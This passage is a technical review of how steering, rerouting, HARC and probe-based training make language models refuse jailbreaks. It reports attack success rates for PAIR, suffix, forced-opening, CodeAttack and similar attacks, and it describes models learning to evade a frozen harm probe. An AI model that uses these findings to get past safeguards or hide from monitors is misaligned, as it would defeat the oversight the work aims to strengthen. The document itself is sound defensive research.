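CAST's performance varies widely between studies. On Qwen2.5-7B, Sheng and colleagues found that it stopped 67% of attacks, up from 21% without a defence. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested the same model with six of the seven kinds of attack that Sheng and colleagues used and found almost no effect (42.0%, compared with 41.4%). On Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan's judge counted every attack against CAST as successful, but only 9.5% of the answers to harmful prompts were coherent. The steering had mostly produced repetitive text, which the judge counted as compliance.

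All three groups compared CAST with their own method. CAST's results depend on the layer, threshold and steering strength, so a poor score may be due to badly chosen settings. The incoherent answers may also explain why stronger steering sometimes raised ASR in Guan and colleagues' experiments, though nobody has checked this.

Dang and colleagues' own method, TERM, uses neither a harm probe nor a refusal vector. It measures attention entropy, which is near 0 when a token draws information from only a few earlier tokens and near 1 when it draws evenly on many. At each step of the answer, TERM compares the entropy of recent tokens with that of the last part of the prompt. Increases beyond a small margin feed into a running value C between 0 and 1, which then scales the update that one layer makes to the latest tokens:

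h_out′ = h_in + ω(h_out − h_in), with ω = max(1 − βC, −1)

When ω is 1, the layer works as usual. When ω is 0, the layer changes nothing, and a negative ω reverses the layer's update. The constant β sets how strongly the layer responds to C.

TERM stopped 97.0% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, 98.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and 89.3% on Gemma-2-9B. Over-refusal fell on all three, for example from 5.6% to 1.4% on Llama. The closest competitor, AdaSteer, adapts its steering strength to each prompt and stopped 91.9% of attacks on Llama, with 2.1% over-refusal.

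TERM helped other models less. On Qwen3-8B, the share of attacks stopped rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%, and on Qwen3-14B over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Dang and colleagues warn that C does not measure harm, since harmless answers can also raise it. TERM is therefore not strictly an internal gate. Its selectivity also depends heavily on calibration. Removing the comparison with the prompt raised over-refusal on Llama from 1.4% to 77.8%. Dang and colleagues left adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

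### Why a readable signal may be a poor lever

Later layers may not use the numbers that a probe reads. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state, *a* and *b*, are both high for harmful prompts, but the later layers base refusal only on *b*. A probe could detect harm perfectly from *a*, but raising *a* would not make the model refuse, and could damage the answer if other parts of the model use *a* for something else.

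Bosco and Srinivasan studied Falcon-Mamba's "step size", which controls how much each token changes the model's running state. A probe on the step size separated carefully matched harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.95, but holding it constant did not change refusals. Amplifying their detector's own direction also failed to control refusal, so they steered with a difference of means instead.

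Even a difference of means may fail if it is computed from the wrong activations. When Bosco and Srinivasan computed it from what a layer adds to the hidden state, steering cut the attack success rate on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 6%. When they computed it from the accumulated hidden state and applied it with the same strength, the rate was 100%. Changing where they added the vector made no difference.

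Kwon tried using the harm direction to make Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse. Under the prefill attack, the model refused at most 7% of harmful requests. Adding the harm direction to the hidden states of the answer raised refusals to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same length. On prompts that Kwon had not used to compute the direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. The harm direction clearly has a specific effect, but any change of that size to the hidden states would probably have produced some of the 48%.

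Kwon also found that replacing the hidden state at the start of the answer made the model refuse every harmful request, whether the replacement was an average from harmful prompts or, as a control, from harmless ones. The refusals therefore came from interrupting the attack, not from information about harm.

Adding the harm direction to the answer made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. Raising the strength by half increased refusals to 74% of harmful requests and 28% of harmless ones. At double strength, the model's output became incoherent. Adding the direction to the prompt as well as the answer, at the original strength, made the model refuse 58% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. Kwon attributes the refusals of harmless requests to steering the prompt, which makes the model classify them as harmful. Kwon concludes that the harm signal is useful for monitoring but not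 for steering.

That conclusion applies to the harm direction but not to every vector. Kwon also subtracted the average hidden state under the attack from the average early in the model's ordinary refusals, using the corresponding part of the answer. Adding this difference early in the answer restored refusals on 74% of new harmful prompts, while a random vector of the same length restored none. It raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. The same procedure restored 69% on Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. This vector captures the shift from complying to refusing, whereas the harm direction captures only what the model recognises in the request. It is unknown whether the vector would work against other attacks.

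Steering also has to start early. Adding the harm direction over the first half of the response restored about as many refusals as adding it throughout (42% and 41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. If a detector fires only halfway through an answer, a block can still stop the rest, but this kind of steering is probably too late.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how refusal vectors take effect in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. About 10% of the connections between the models' components carried 85% of the effect. In the two smaller models, vectors from three different training methods used largely the same connections, although the vectors pointed in quite different directions. Most of the effect also remained when the researchers set 85–96% of a vector's numbers to zero.

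These results fit the toy example with a and b, because later layers seem to respond to only a small part of the added vector. So a developer has to test a vector by adding it and counting how many harmful and how many harmless requests the model refuses.

### Steering models that reason first

A reasoning model's chain of thought can counteract steering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They steered the model away from refusal and counted how many it then answered.

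With its original reasoning in place, the steered model answered 39% of requests. Without any reasoning, it answered 70%, so the original reasoning had helped maintain its refusals. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, it answered 94%. It still answered 48% with the new reasoning kept and steering turned off. The written reasoning and the hidden states therefore each influence the decision, and steering works best when it can change both.

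A gate would have to steer in the opposite direction, towards refusal. If the same pattern holds, adding a refusal vector may do little once the model has finished reasoning and already leans towards complying. The system would then need to steer from the first token of the reasoning, or discard the reasoning and generate it again. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and did not steer it towards refusal, so this remains a hypothesis.

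### What each response costs

A fixed refusal is the sensible default for a developer with a reliable detector. It works whenever the detector is right, and no gated steering method covered here has clearly outperformed it when both use the same detector. Rewriting is worth the extra time if false alarms are common and a cautious answer would still help the user. Steering is more attractive when the service can't hold back an answer for checking, but developers need to test its strength carefully on ordinary requests, such as maths, as well as on alarming ones.

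| Response | Delay | Over-refusal | Damage to harmless answers | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | Little if the detector reads only the request; the whole answer if it waits for the finished text | Rose from 10.8% to 12.4% in the test by Guan and colleagues | A false alarm loses the whole answer; other answers stay the same | Text is enough with a text monitor; a probe needs hidden states |
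| Safe rewrite | The time to write a second answer, on top of any wait for the first | Rose from 10.8% to 12.0% in the same test | A flagged answer may lose useful detail | As for a fixed refusal, plus a second call to the model |
| Refusal vector after an alarm | Little, since the model writes only one answer | No increase on prompts like the detector's training data; similar to a fixed refusal on OR-Bench in the test by Bosco and Srinivasan | A false alarm can cause a refusal or broken text; other answers stay the same | Reading and changing hidden states |
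| Learned steering (AlphaSteer) | Little: one extra matrix calculation at each steered layer | Answers to safe XSTest prompts fell by 1 to 3 percentage points in the tests by Sheng and colleagues | Small changes are possible in any answer, especially to unfamiliar kinds of prompt | Reading and changing hidden states |
| Stronger existing steering | A second answer, if the system regenerates after the alarm | Can rise quickly: from 12% to 28% when Kwon raised the strength by half | Text can break down at high strength | Reading and changing hidden states |

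## Training the model so that harmful states stop or trigger refusal

Blocking and steering depend on extra software that reads the hidden states while the model runs. Fine-tuning avoids this by changing the weights so that the model itself breaks off a harmful answer or turns it into a refusal. However, this leaves no threshold to adjust, so if the model disrupts too many harmless conversations, the developer has to train it again.

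### Representation rerouting, step by step

Representation rerouting, the method of Zou and colleagues, trains a model on two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set holds harmful text, and training changes the model's hidden states on it. To build this set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, and discarded any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they planned to test on. The retain set holds text that the model should process as before. It consists of ordinary conversations, XSTest prompts and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals, included so that training doesn't weaken the model's existing refusals.

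Collecting the right hidden states is difficult with a model that refuses well. After a plainly harmful request, the model leans towards refusing, so its hidden states may differ from those it has once a jailbreak has succeeded. Zou and colleagues therefore used harmful answers with the requests removed. With no request to refuse, the model processes the answer more as it would while writing one. Adding this data cut the average attack success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

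Training uses two copies of the model. One is the frozen original, which only supplies hidden states for comparison. The other has LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, small matrices added to the original weights, and training changes only the adapters.

1. Both copies read the same harmful text. The rerouting loss measures how closely the new hidden state still points in the original direction:

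   L_s = ReLU(cos(h_new, h_orig)), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

2. Both copies read the same text from the retain set. The retain loss is the distance between the two hidden states:

   L_r = ‖h_new − h_orig‖

3. The training algorithm adjusts the adapters to reduce a weighted sum of the two:

   L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r

Suppose the original hidden state on a harmful token is (3, 4), which has length 5.

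| New hidden state | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25/25 = 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 15/25 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0/25 = 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25/25 = −1 | 0 |

Training turns the hidden state until it is at right angles to the original. The ReLU removes any reward for turning it further, towards the opposite direction. The loss doesn't depend on the hidden state's length, so (40, −30) also scores 0. Even so, hidden states on harmful text often became much longer in the trained models.

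The weights of the two losses change during training. At step t of T,

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 training steps. The weight on the rerouting loss, which disrupts the harmful states, starts at 10, reaches 7.5 halfway, and ends at 5. The weight on keeping everything else the same rises from 0 to 2.5 halfway and 5 at the end. The early steps therefore mostly disrupt the harmful states. The rerouting loss applies at layers 10 and 20, to the tokens of both requests and answers. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

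Zou and colleagues trained the new state to be at right angles to the original so that it would be as useless as possible for continuing the harmful text. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many vectors are at right angles to any given one, and the loss doesn't favour one that leads to a refusal. The researchers mentioned the refusal direction and the end-of-text token as possible targets, but left both to future work.

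### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested the method on two models current in 2024. The table shows the ASR (%) for six of their ten tests and the average over all ten.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting | Mistral-7B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Optimised suffix | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Forced opening of the answer | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
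| Optimised input vectors | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Steering away from refusal | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

Capability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, Llama 3 went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53.

For Llama 3, the biggest gains came on the attacks that bypass refusal most directly. The model still enters the hidden states that rerouting has changed, even under a forced opening or steering. The attack with optimised input vectors is stronger than anything an ordinary user could attempt, because the attacker feeds the model arbitrary numbers instead of words.

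A Mistral model that other researchers had trained against optimised suffixes resisted them slightly better than the rerouted model did, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.8% compared with 11.2%. But its average ASR was 31.7%, and it scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. These results fit the claim that acting on the harmful state generalises better than training on one kind of attack.

The tests covered single-turn conversations, however, and Chua and colleagues note that multi-turn attacks can bypass even strong defences that work on hidden states.

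The same procedure worked on a model that reads images and on one that calls software functions. When the researchers optimised an image to obtain a harmful answer, rerouting cut the attack success rate from 91.0% to 14.3%. When they forced the function-calling model to begin its response with a function call, rerouting cut the share of harmful requests it carried out from 82% to 14%. Its score on an ordinary function-calling benchmark rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

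Rerouting increased over-refusal. Zou and colleagues took 500 harmless requests from WildChat and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained typical refusal phrases. For the rerouted models, they also counted an answer if its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, suggested gibberish. The rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. For Llama that means 20 more failures in 500 ordinary requests, which is a noticeable drawback for a product. Zou and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests. XSTest would have been too easy a test because the retain set included its prompts.

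In ablations, leaving the refusal examples out of Llama's retain set lowered the average ASR from 2.5% to 0.6% but reduced capability. Another ablation replaced the cosine loss with one that pulls hidden states towards a random vector. On Llama 3, two of three versions of this loss failed to train and the third had an ASR of 9.7%. On Mistral, the random-vector losses gave a lower ASR than the cosine loss, in one case 2.8% instead of 7.0%, but the MT-Bench score fell to 7.1. The cosine loss is easier to train with and preserves capability better, but it doesn't always give the lowest ASR.

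The harmful examples should also include any kind of misuse the developer is especially worried about. Zou and colleagues split their harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate Llama 3 model on each. Each model resisted requests from its own category well, but resisted other requests less well the more they differed from its training data. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better than training on cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of category.

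### Rerouting compared with a probe that stops the answer

Zou and colleagues also used the circuit-breaker and retain sets to train two probes, one linear and one a small neural network (an MLP), to predict which set a token came from using its hidden state. If either probe flagged any token of an answer, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. They set the thresholds so that over-refusal on WildChat roughly matched the rerouted model's, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. Each cell gives the average ASR over five tests, then the share of WildChat requests refused.

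| Safeguard | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% / 2.2% | 80.6% / 2.0% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% / 6.2% | 19.0% / 3.6% |
| MLP probe | 6.8% / 6.2% | 14.3% / 3.6% |
| Rerouting | 3.1% / 6.2% | 11.2% / 3.4% |

Rerouting was better on average, but probing gave most of the benefit without changing the model. On Mistral, the MLP probe beat rerouting on handwritten jailbreaks (5.2% against 6.8%) and on optimised input vectors (13.0% against 15.7%).

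The probes' figures in this test are probably too favourable because, as Zou and colleagues emphasise, the attackers didn't know about the probes and didn't optimise against them. But the probes were also simple. They read only one layer, and a single odd token could trigger them, which forces the developer to set a high threshold. Cunningham and colleagues later got better results by averaging over 16 tokens and reading every layer. As far as these studies show, nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a probe of that kind, so the size of rerouting's advantage is uncertain.

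### Gibberish instead of a refusal

A rerouted model's changed weights produce different hidden states on harmful text, and the later layers can't continue the text sensibly from those states. The model does this without containing an explicit detector.

Zou and colleagues traced this process in answers about making an illegal drug, where the attacker had supplied the opening words. When the opening was plainly worded, the hidden states of both models turned away from their original direction from layer 10 onwards, while the models were still processing it. When the researchers split the drug's name with hyphens, the change in Mistral appeared only after the model had begun generating text. They describe this as common under attack, with the model starting a harmful answer and then switching to meaningless text before it gives any useful information.

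This frustrates an attacker as much as a refusal would, but an ordinary user who triggers it by accident sees what looks like a broken product, with no hint that rephrasing the question might help. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects this change in the hidden states, stops the answer and displays a proper message. That would make the failure easier to understand but would also bring back the extra component that rerouting was supposed to make unnecessary.

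### HARC: training towards a refusal

HARC, from researchers at Microsoft, Tsinghua University and Southeast University, trains a model so that harmful states lead to a refusal rather than broken text. It uses the four directions from Chua and colleagues' study of jailbreaks: harmfulness and refusal, each measured in the prompt and in the answer.

The method works only at layers where harmfulness and refusal are separate. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four directions overlap heavily at layer 12, but by layer 27 the harmfulness directions are nearly at right angles to the refusal directions. A jailbreak can then suppress one without the other. Chua and colleagues give each layer the score

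(1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the answer) × |cos(prompt harm, answer harm)| × |cos(prompt refusal, answer refusal)|

A layer scores well if harmfulness and refusal differ but each is similar in the prompt and the answer. If the two cosines between harmfulness and refusal are 0.1 and 0.3, and the two between prompt and answer are 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.19. If they are 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the score is 0.03. HARC starts by training the two highest-scoring layers and increases this to four over the first 1,000 steps.

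At each chosen layer, let p_harm be the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the message and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the template and the refusal direction. The losses are

harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

These are hinge losses, which fall to zero once a value is on the right side of a limit. A harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = −0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, most of it from the missing refusal signal. A harmless prompt with the same values has a loss of 0.4, all from the false harm signal. The same formulas apply to the answer, using the hidden state averaged over its first 32 tokens and the two answer directions.

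These formulas contain no term that makes refusal depend on harm, although the method's name refers to coupling. Each direction has its own target, based on whether the prompt is labeled harmful or harmless. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises only indirectly during training. There is some evidence that it does. In the trained layers, the harmfulness and refusal directions became more alike, and successful DAN and PAIR prompts moved close to plain harmful requests along both directions. Measuring a model trained on refusal text alone in the same way would show how much of this is due to the new losses.

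Two further terms complete the objective. The first protects ordinary behaviour by comparing the next-token probabilities of the original model (p) and the trained one (q) on harmless conversations:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

If the original model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives each 0.5, this Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0.37. If the probabilities haven't changed, it is 0. The second term is ordinary supervised training on written refusals to harmful requests. HARC is therefore a hybrid of refusal training and an internal gate:

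L = L_prompt + L_answer + 10 L_KL + L_refusal text

The directions themselves drift as the weights change. Every 200 of the 4,000 steps, Chua and colleagues compute them again on the current model, mix 30% of the new direction with 70% of the old one, and choose the layers again. (Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, penalise changes along refusal directions during later fine-tuning, but don't link refusal to harm.)

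### What each part of HARC contributes

Chua and colleagues trained versions of HARC with some of the terms left out. Each cell gives the result for Llama-3.1-8B, then Qwen-2.5-7B. For the attack scores, a judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 100, so a score of 12 doesn't mean that 12% of attacks succeeded.

| Training | Average of PAIR, persuasion and CodeAttack | CodeAttack alone | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
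|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 / 63.1 | 35.0 / 41.7 | 10.9% / 9.1% |
| Refusal text only | 18.0 / 31.2 | 45.5 / 50.5 | 23.9% / 33.9% |
| Refusal text and KL | 23.3 / 40.0 | 39.0 / 49.0 | 6.5% / 9.6% |
| With the prompt loss added | 12.0 / 14.7 | 27.0 / 27.0 | 3.9% / 5.7% |
| With the answer loss added | 11.3 / 21.7 | 22.0 / 33.0 | 7.8% / 10.4% |
| With both (full HARC) | 12.0 / 17.3 | 29.0 / 34.0 | 3.5% / 2.6% |

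Training on refusal text alone made the models refuse far more harmless prompts, and adding the KL term removed nearly all of that increase. Much of HARC's low over-refusal therefore comes from a term that doesn't use harmfulness directions and that a developer could add to ordinary refusal training. The direction losses account for the extra robustness, since adding both to refusal text and the KL term roughly halved the attack score. Over-refusal also fell.

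The case for training both the prompt and the answer is weaker. Chua and colleagues argue that the answer loss should catch attacks such as CodeAttack, where the harm signal is missing from the prompt. The version with only the answer loss had the lowest CodeAttack score on Llama, but the prompt loss worked better on Qwen. On both models, full HARC did worse against CodeAttack than either version with a single loss. Its advantage is that it refuses fewer safe prompts, though on Llama it differs from the prompt-only version by only about one prompt.

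CodeAttack remains the hardest case for HARC. Chua and colleagues say this is because HARC can strengthen only a harm signal that the model already has. After training, CodeAttack prompts still looked like harmless ones. They attribute this to the losses having almost no effect on a hidden state at right angles to the harmfulness direction, but that can't be right, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles. A simpler explanation is that HARC's harmful training prompts came from Zou and colleagues' set of plainly worded requests. Training taught the model to respond more strongly to the signal those requests produce, and a request disguised as code doesn't produce it. If so, adding disguised requests to the training data might help. Chua and colleagues suggest including them when measuring the directions, but haven't tested this.

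HARC also made larger models more resistant to attacks, but it no longer reduced over-refusal. On Llama-3.1-70B, the average score over four attacks fell from 61.8 to 6.4, while the XSTest refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 6.5%. On Qwen-2.5-72B, the attack score fell from 52.3 to 14.8. Refusals on CoCoNot, the other over-refusal test, rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. The larger models refused few harmless prompts to begin with, so HARC had less over-refusal to correct.

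### Using a probe's score as the training signal

Rerouting and HARC specify where hidden states should go. A developer could instead train a probe to recognise harm, then train the model to score low on that probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this approach with a four-step procedure whose objective includes no written refusals or human preferences.

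1. Train a probe on the hidden states of 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled exchanges.
2. Give the model a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, let it write its own answers, and use the probe to compute a score z for every token of each answer. A positive score means harmful.
3. Adjust LoRA adapters to reduce the average of max(0, 1 + z) over these tokens, plus a KL term that keeps the model close to the original on ordinary conversations.
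4. Update the probe on the same 1,500 labelled answers, using the changed model's hidden states, and return to step 2.

A token with z = 2 adds a loss of 3, one with z = −0.5 adds 0.5, and one with z below −1 adds nothing. Because the probe's score is a formula applied to the hidden state, the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the score and change the weights to reduce the loss.

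The danger is that the weights may change in a way that lowers the score without improving the answers. Suppose the probe computes z = a − 2, where a is one number in the hidden state. Harmful text has a = 4 and harmless text a = 0, so they score 2 and −2. Training could lower a by 4 everywhere. Harmful text would now score −2 and have no loss, but the later layers could adapt to the shift and write exactly the same harmful answer. The model would have learned to hide from the probe. (No intention is necessary for this, since training favours any change that reduces the loss.)

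Updating the probe is meant to stop the model from lowering the loss by shifting a by the same amount for all text. After the shift, harmful text has a = 0 and harmless text a = −4, so an updated probe would compute z = a + 2. Harmful text would score 2 again, and the loss would return. One way the model could still lower the loss is to write answers that no longer resemble harmful ones.

The experiments support both parts of this argument. When the probe was frozen, the probe loss fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. Much as in the example, the hidden states of harmful and harmless text had moved across the probe's boundary together, and a new probe could still separate them. Updating the probe regularly made harmful answers much rarer, and the probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. Training a new probe from scratch after every step worked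 about as well as updating the old one.

### Safety and over-refusal after probe training

To test whether probes could create safe behaviour in a model that lacked it, the researchers used Mistral 7B, which had not been trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal they had removed by ablation. Besides a linear probe, they tried a set of 16 probes on top of a small non-linear layer. This set treats text as harmless only if all 16 probe scores are below zero. They tested each model on 40 new harmful prompts and scored the results from 0 (nothing harmful) to 1.

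| Model and probe | Plain request | Optimised suffix | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 16 probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama without refusal, before training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
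| 16 probes, updated | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The difference between frozen and updated probes is too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less reliable because there were only 40 prompts. The same trained Llama model with the updated linear probe scored 0.22 in this test and 0.35 in another test on the same plain requests.

At most 1% of these models' answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Some answers replaced the request with something harmless, such as a recipe for chicken fajitas instead of a bomb-making tutorial. Others only appeared to comply, for instance with a program that did nothing. Many were broken text, particularly from Mistral. The training objective rewards answers that the probe classifies as harmless, but it doesn't specify what a good answer would be. When asked for a guide to driving someone to suicide, one model began "What a wonderful topic!"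 and then gave advice on supporting a person at risk. A test that checks only for harmful instructions would give that answer a good score, even though developers wouldn't want to release a model that responds this way.

Measured over-refusal was low. With updated probes, the trained models refused between 0% and 6% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 1% to 2% before training. But this test is poorly suited to models that avoid harm without refusing, because a judge that looks for refusals may not count it as a failure when such a model misreads a harmless question or answers it with nonsense. Zou and colleagues had added a check for gibberish for this reason. Benchmarks of general ability are somewhat reassuring, since the researchers selected models that kept at least 95% of their original average, but the Llama model's score for following instructions still fell from 0.58 to 0.51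 with either kind of updated probe.

The same method produced normal, coherent answers when the goal was honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty and tested it on prompts that put pressure on a model to contradict what it had said it believed. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe. This may be because the honest model had an obvious alternative, which was to state what it believed. The other two models had either lost the ability to refuse or never acquired it. If so, probe training might produce proper refusals when the model already knows how to refuse, or when the developer adds some written refusals as HARC does. The study didn't test either condition.

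### Whether a probe still works after training against it

If a developer trains a model against a probe, the probe may stop working as a monitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025 because a model may learn to evade the tools people use to check it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2026 that the technique is reasonable to study.

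To test the concern, the researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models. For harmfulness, a new probe's AUROC was 0.88 on the original Mistral model and 0.85 to 0.87 after training with updated probes. On Llama, it was 0.89 before and 0.87 to 0.90 after. For dishonesty, it stayed at 0.98 or above. Results were similar on three other datasets, where the largest drop was 0.06. So training had not removed the difference between harmful and harmless text from the hidden states.

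This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a monitor, but the main test ran the probes on BeaverTails answers, which the trained model hadn't written. A monitor in a product has to catch harmful answers that the model produces after training, including the ones that got past the training probe. Those are rare and may be unusual, so good average performance on text from other sources doesn't guarantee that a probe would flag them. The harmlessness training also lasted at most 50 steps. With frozen probes, the model learned to evade the probe within that time, and with longer training it might learn to evade updated probes too.

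## Comparing these methods with refusal training on equal terms

Most studies compare an internal gate with an unprotected model or with other internal gates. But a developer can always do more refusal training instead, so it matters how gates and refusal training compare in the same experiment. Chua and colleagues compared HARC with refusal training and several methods that act on hidden states, and found that HARC gave the best overall trade-off. Guan and colleagues found that DPO worked better than three kinds of steering.

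### What has to match

The methods have to be compared on the same base model, because models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks before anyone adds a safeguard. In tests by Guan and colleagues, the AIM role-play jailbreak succeeded on 83.3% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B and 16.6% of those to Llama-3.1-8B. An attack success rate of 15% would be a large improvement for the first model and almost none for the second.

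For a fair comparison, each method also needs the same training examples, a similar amount of training and similar care in choosing its settings. Otherwise, a method may do best only because it had better data or because the researchers knew it better.

A fair comparison also has to use the same attacks and the same judge for every method. Guan and colleagues checked their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, against 624 answers that one of them had labelled. The human labels put 58.7% of the answers as harmful. The judge's figure would have been 59.1% with its final instructions and 62.3% with an earlier version of them. An error of 3.6 percentage points, as with the earlier version, could reverse the ranking of two methods with similar scores.

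ASR should be reported with an over-refusal rate, but one pair of numbers per method may not show which method is better. Suppose a detector has an ASR of 10% and an over-refusal rate of 4%, while a DPO model has 5% and 12%. To compare them, the developer can lower the detector's threshold until it also refuses 12% of harmless requests. At that over-refusal rate, the detector is better if its ASR is 3%, and DPO is better if the detector's ASR is 8%. Training methods have similar settings, such as the share of harmless examples, which should also be varied.

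### HARC's benchmark

Chua and colleagues tested each method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with four attacks: PAIR, persuasion, CodeAttack and DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested fictional scenes. Each cell in the table gives the Llama result first. "Refusal text" is supervised fine-tuning on written refusals. RepBend, like circuit breakers, fine-tunes a model to change its hidden states on harmful text. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

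| Method | Attack score | XSTest refusals (%) | CoCoNot refusals (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 / 63.2 | 10.9 / 9.1 | 7.4 / 9.4 | 66.8 / 71.4 |
| Refusal text | 15.7 / 25.7 | 23.9 / 33.9 | 27.5 / 40.9 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| DPO | 6.7 / 32.4 | 48.8 / 16.5 | 22.1 / 15.4 | 64.5 / 70.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0 / 50.9 | 11.3 / 5.7 | 5.4 / 8.1 | 66.6 / 70.1 |
| RepBend | 7.8 / 1.9 | 87.8 / 100 | 80.5 / 100 | 55.1 / 46.2 |
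| CAST | 35.5 / 58.9 | 28.3 / 12.6 | 26.2 / 13.4 | 55.9 / 69.8 |
| HARC | 9.2 / 13.3 | 3.5 / 2.6 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 67.0 / 71.7 |
| HARC, then DPO | 1.5 / 26.0 | 10.0 / 5.7 | 19.5 / 9.4 | 66.0 / 71.1 |

Chua and colleagues call their attack score an ASR, but it is again the judge's average rating, rescaled. A score of 25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every answer got a 2 out of 5, the rating for an answer that gives a warning or general, impartial information.

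The table supports the claim that HARC has the best trade-off, since no other method has a comparable attack score with so few refusals on both models. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that HARC is the most robust, which the table doesn't support. RepBend has a lower attack score than HARC on both models, and DPO has a lower one on Llama. DPO's lead over HARC on Llama comes entirely from CodeAttack, where DPO scores 15.7 and HARC scores 29.0. On the other three attacks, HARC averages 2.7 and DPO averages 3.7.

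Chua and colleagues also say that HARC is the only method that doesn't make the model worse in any of the three categories (attacks, over-refusal and general ability). This is true of the averages, but on Llama, circuit breakers fall short only because general ability fell from 66.8 to 66.6, a change too small to mean anything. A better argument for HARC is that circuit breakers hardly protected Qwen.

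The claims about combining HARC with DPO are the least accurate. Chua and colleagues say the combination gives Llama "complete robustness" while leaving over-refusal unchanged, but CodeAttack still scored 6.0 and CoCoNot refusals rose from 7.4% to 19.5%. On Qwen, adding DPO roughly doubled HARC's attack score. CodeAttack fell from 34.0 to 19.0, but PAIR rose from 14.0 to 35.0, persuasion from 4.0 to 27.0 and DeepInception from 1.0 to 23.0. One possible reason is that DPO ran after HARC and its objective has no term to preserve what HARC had trained. Running DPO first would test this, but Chua and colleagues did not report that experiment.

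### How well the training was matched

HARC and the refusal-text model used the same training examples and number of steps. The fairest baseline also adds HARC's KL term to the refusal-text training, because that term accounts for much of HARC's low over-refusal. HARC's attack score was still about half of that baseline's, which is the study's best evidence that the internal losses add something to refusal training.

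The comparison with DPO is much less controlled. HARC training ran for 4,000 steps on batches of 24 examples, whereas DPO training ran for about 188 steps on batches of 16 preference pairs from a different dataset. The DPO recipe also seems to have suited neither model, since it made Llama refuse nearly half of the safe XSTest prompts and left Qwen fairly easy to attack.

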